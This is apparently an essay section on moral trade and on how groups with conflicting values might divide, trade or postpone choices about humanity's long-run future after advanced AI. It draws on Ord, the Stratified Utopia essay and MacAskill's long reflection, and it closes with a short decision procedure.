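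Ord calls this kind of exchange a moral trade, meaning one that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In one of his examples, Victoria cares a great deal about animals and Paul cares about global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he wouldn't find it hard to stop eating meat. He becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both think the world is better for it, because each gave up something fairly small for something they consider important.

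People with directly opposed views can trade too. Ord imagines a supporter of gun rights and a supporter of gun control who each plan to give $1,000 to campaigns on opposite sides of the same bill. The donations would largely cancel out, so the two agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. The deal can still work if they disagree about some of the facts. Suppose each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then thinks the two donations together have the same effect as giving $500 to their own campaign. Each should still prefer that the $2,000 go to Oxfam if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their own campaign.

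The liberal pluralist and the supporter of preference extrapolation have exactly opposite scores for central control and open release. So if they were about to fund rival campaigns, both might do better to spend the money on verification tools instead.

*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) formalises this idea and argues that well-structured trades can benefit even Democrats and Republicans, or opponents in the abortion debate. People have made some real trades, mostly of votes. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in safe states with voters in swing states, so that supporters of Ralph Nader and of the Democratic candidate could swap votes and have them cast where they would do more good. An appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money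 to charity, but it closed before anyone could trade.

#### What a trade needs

Each party has to know that the other is keeping the deal, which Ord calls factual trust. Receipts, inspections and deposits can help. It is harder to know that the other party wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Paul might have been about to give up meat, and an AI company that accepts payment for withholding a model might never have planned to release it. Ord thinks that contract law can't solve this, and that the problem is smallest when the deal is short and the parties know each other's character. Agreements about the long-run future of AI would usually last a long time and involve rivals.

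Trade can also reward bad behaviour, since someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord isn't very worried, because people who saw that their offers were making things worse would stop making them. That seems right for offers, but a threat doesn't depend on the victim offering anything. In an example from Forethought, Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat a large number of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over some of his resources. Bob will probably think the world is worse with Alice in it, whether or not he gives in.

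Forethought considers threats a serious danger. If bad things matter much more than good ones, using even a small share of the future's resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value. Forethought is also unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last.

A deal can be good for both parties and bad for everyone else. Animals and people who haven't been born can't bargain, so the deal will reflect their interests only if one of the parties cares about them.

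The parties also have to divide the gains. An article in The Loop, a political science blog, argues that negotiation encourages people to try to win, by deception and threats if necessary. It recommends deliberation instead, in which people explain what they have at stake and make concessions in proportion. Deliberation is probably fairer, but comparing stakes again raises the problem of finding a common scale.

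### Dividing the universe

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, applies the logic of trade to everything humanity might ever reach. Some values, which its author calls "mundane", are mostly about things close to home, such as raising children, going to parties or looking after a holy place. A universe ten times larger would do very little for them. "Exotic" values, such as creating as much happiness as possible, always benefit from more resources, wherever those resources are. So Earth and its surroundings could be used to satisfy mundane values, and the distant galaxies to satisfy exotic ones.

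The author pictures this as a series of shells around Earth. On Earth, people still drive to school, work and go out at weekends, but there is no extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out, people live for centuries or have mechanical bodies. The outermost shells contain whatever is best according to the exotic values, even if nobody alive today would recognise it as good.

A footnote gives a simple model. Under mundane values, all the nearby resources are worth 100 points and all the distant ones are worth 1, with the reverse under exotic values.

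| Division | Mundane values | Exotic values |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of everything | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Mundane values get what is near, exotic values what is distant | 100 | 100 |
| Mundane values get everything | 101 | 0 |

If the two sides separate, each gets 100 of a possible 101 points, or about 99% of what it wants. Both do better than they would with an equal split, so the deal doesn't require a common scale. It does require that neither side can take everything, because a side that could would get 101 points without a deal and have no selfish reason to accept 100.

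The author estimates about a 5% chance that something like this happens, by multiplying the chances of four conditions: 75% that resources go to whichever values care about them most, 50% that the two kinds of value have comparable influence, 45% that they still want different resources when the division happens, and 30% that the division lasts. A commenter objected that the author had started with an appealing future and worked backwards to arguments for it, and the author agreed that this was fair. Working backwards this way is much the same as backcasting, and does no harm as long as readers also see the 5% estimate.

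The proposal includes "firewalls" that keep people in the inner shells from learning about the outer ones, so that ordinary life still feels meaningful. After death, they could move outwards if they would have endorsed this on reflection. The firewalls could put off some of the proposal's natural supporters. A liberal pluralist would probably object that people can't use a right to leave for a place they have never heard of.

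#### Values that want everything

Separation works in the model because the two sides want different things. Suppose instead that both want every galaxy, each to fill it with something the other considers worthless. Every galaxy one side gains is then lost to the other. An equal split gives each side half of what it wants, and no trade can make both better off.

Sometimes the same resources can satisfy both sides. In an example from Forethought, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise. But similar values don't always make compromise easier. Two people who think worship matters most, but who worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

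A value with no upper limit can also make a deal unstable. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* explains that someone who always wants more can trade peacefully while there are spare resources, but eventually they will want the space that others are living in, and there will be nothing left to trade.

#### Values that forbid something everywhere

Giving people with different values separate galaxies doesn't help someone who believes a practice is wrong wherever it happens. Suppose a person gives the future 100 points if nobody ever creates minds that suffer, and 0 otherwise. A division that gives this person 99% of the galaxies still gets 0 points from them if anyone creates such minds in the remaining 1%.

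*Stratified Utopia* admits to having no good answer for values that oppose something wherever it happens, but considers such values rare. That seems optimistic, since most people who oppose slavery wouldn't accept a slave colony just because it was far away, and liberal pluralists also oppose domination everywhere.

A trade may still work if one side wants something forbidden and the other side doesn't care much about it. For example, if most people are indifferent to digital minds and treating those minds well is cheap, a minority that cares about them could pay for good treatment everywhere. The trade fails if the other side can't give up what it is doing, or if the objectors think it is wrong to pay people to stop.

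Some conflicts are about a single place, such as the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Some people would mourn if the Jewish temple were never rebuilt there, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. The standard suggestion for things that people can't divide is a lottery. Ord recommends a coin toss for two friends who can't agree on whose project to work on together, which makes sense because each sees some value in the other's project. But a believer who regards losing the site as sacrilege is unlikely to accept a coin toss or its result.

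### Postponing the choice

People who can't divide the future might agree to postpone the choice. In a "long reflection", which Ord and MacAskill have promoted, humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe and then take as long as it needed to work out what future it wants. MacAskill now presents the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, which he defines as a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be.

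Waiting could be very valuable, judging by some of his illustrative numbers. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-term catastrophe, and that the future would then be 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best. If a period of reflection raised the 10% to 20%, the expected value would fall only if the chance of avoiding catastrophe dropped below 40%, because 0.4 × 0.2 is also 8%.

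But people with different visions don't agree on a "best" future to measure against, and those already certain of their values would expect to gain nothing.

#### What waiting costs

About 60 million people die every year, and faster AI progress might save some of them. Andreessen opposes any slowdown for that reason, while someone who gives equal weight to all future generations might accept a long delay to avoid a permanent mistake. So people have to resolve some of their disagreement about values before they can agree on how long to wait.

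*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* warns that waiting could be a mistake if humans will soon lose the ability to influence the future. A long reflection might also continue for centuries without progress. The extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research is a much smaller request, and people could support it without supporting a long reflection.

#### Who guards the waiting period

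During a long reflection, guardians would have to stop every group from acting early, for instance by sending probes to claim distant galaxies or by building a superintelligence to enforce its own values. The guardians would need enormous power for the whole period. Somebody would also have to decide when the reflection was over, and guardians who enjoyed their position might never end it. The post suggests this could take godlike oversight, or institutions that nobody yet knows how to build. Even well-meaning guardians would face the regress about permanent rules.

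#### Deciding in order to postpone

Becoming safe may also require the choices that supporters of waypoint futures want to postpone. For example, if AIs enforce the rules of the waiting period, people have already decided to trust them with power. If one authority decides who may leave the solar system, it has already partly decided who owns the rest of the galaxy.

Making commitments explicitly temporary is a partial solution, which MacAskill includes among the ways to keep options open. For example, governments could ban the settlement of other star systems for 30 years. But they would also have to agree on what happens by default after that. If the ban expires unless everyone renews it, any government that wants to settle space can end it, whereas if it continues unless everyone repeals it, any government that opposes settlement can keep it forever.

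Postponement works best when waiting does little harm and doesn't settle the question in one side's favor. Nobody can reach another galaxy soon, so people lose little by deciding later how to divide distant galaxies, provided that nobody sets off first. Open release of model weights is a harder case. A developer can withhold a model for a year and still release it afterwards, but it can't recall a model that others have copied. That is a reason to wait, although a pluralist could fairly worry that companies that kept their models private would use the year to become too powerful to challenge.

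### A short decision procedure

1. Write down what will probably happen if nobody agrees on anything, who benefits from that, and when it will become hard to reverse.
2. Ask each group to mark every proposed action as better than this default, worse, or about the same. If no group marks an action as worse and at least one marks it as better, take it.
3. If the groups want different things, or care about the same things to different degrees, look for a trade or a division. Reject deals that reward threats or leave outsiders to pay.
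4. If both groups want the same indivisible thing, or one forbids what the other can't give up, ask whether the decision can wait. If it can, postpone it until a fixed date and agree on what happens then.
5. If it can't wait, some group will lose. Use a procedure that as many groups as possible accepted beforehand, prefer options that people can later reverse, and record the losers' objections.
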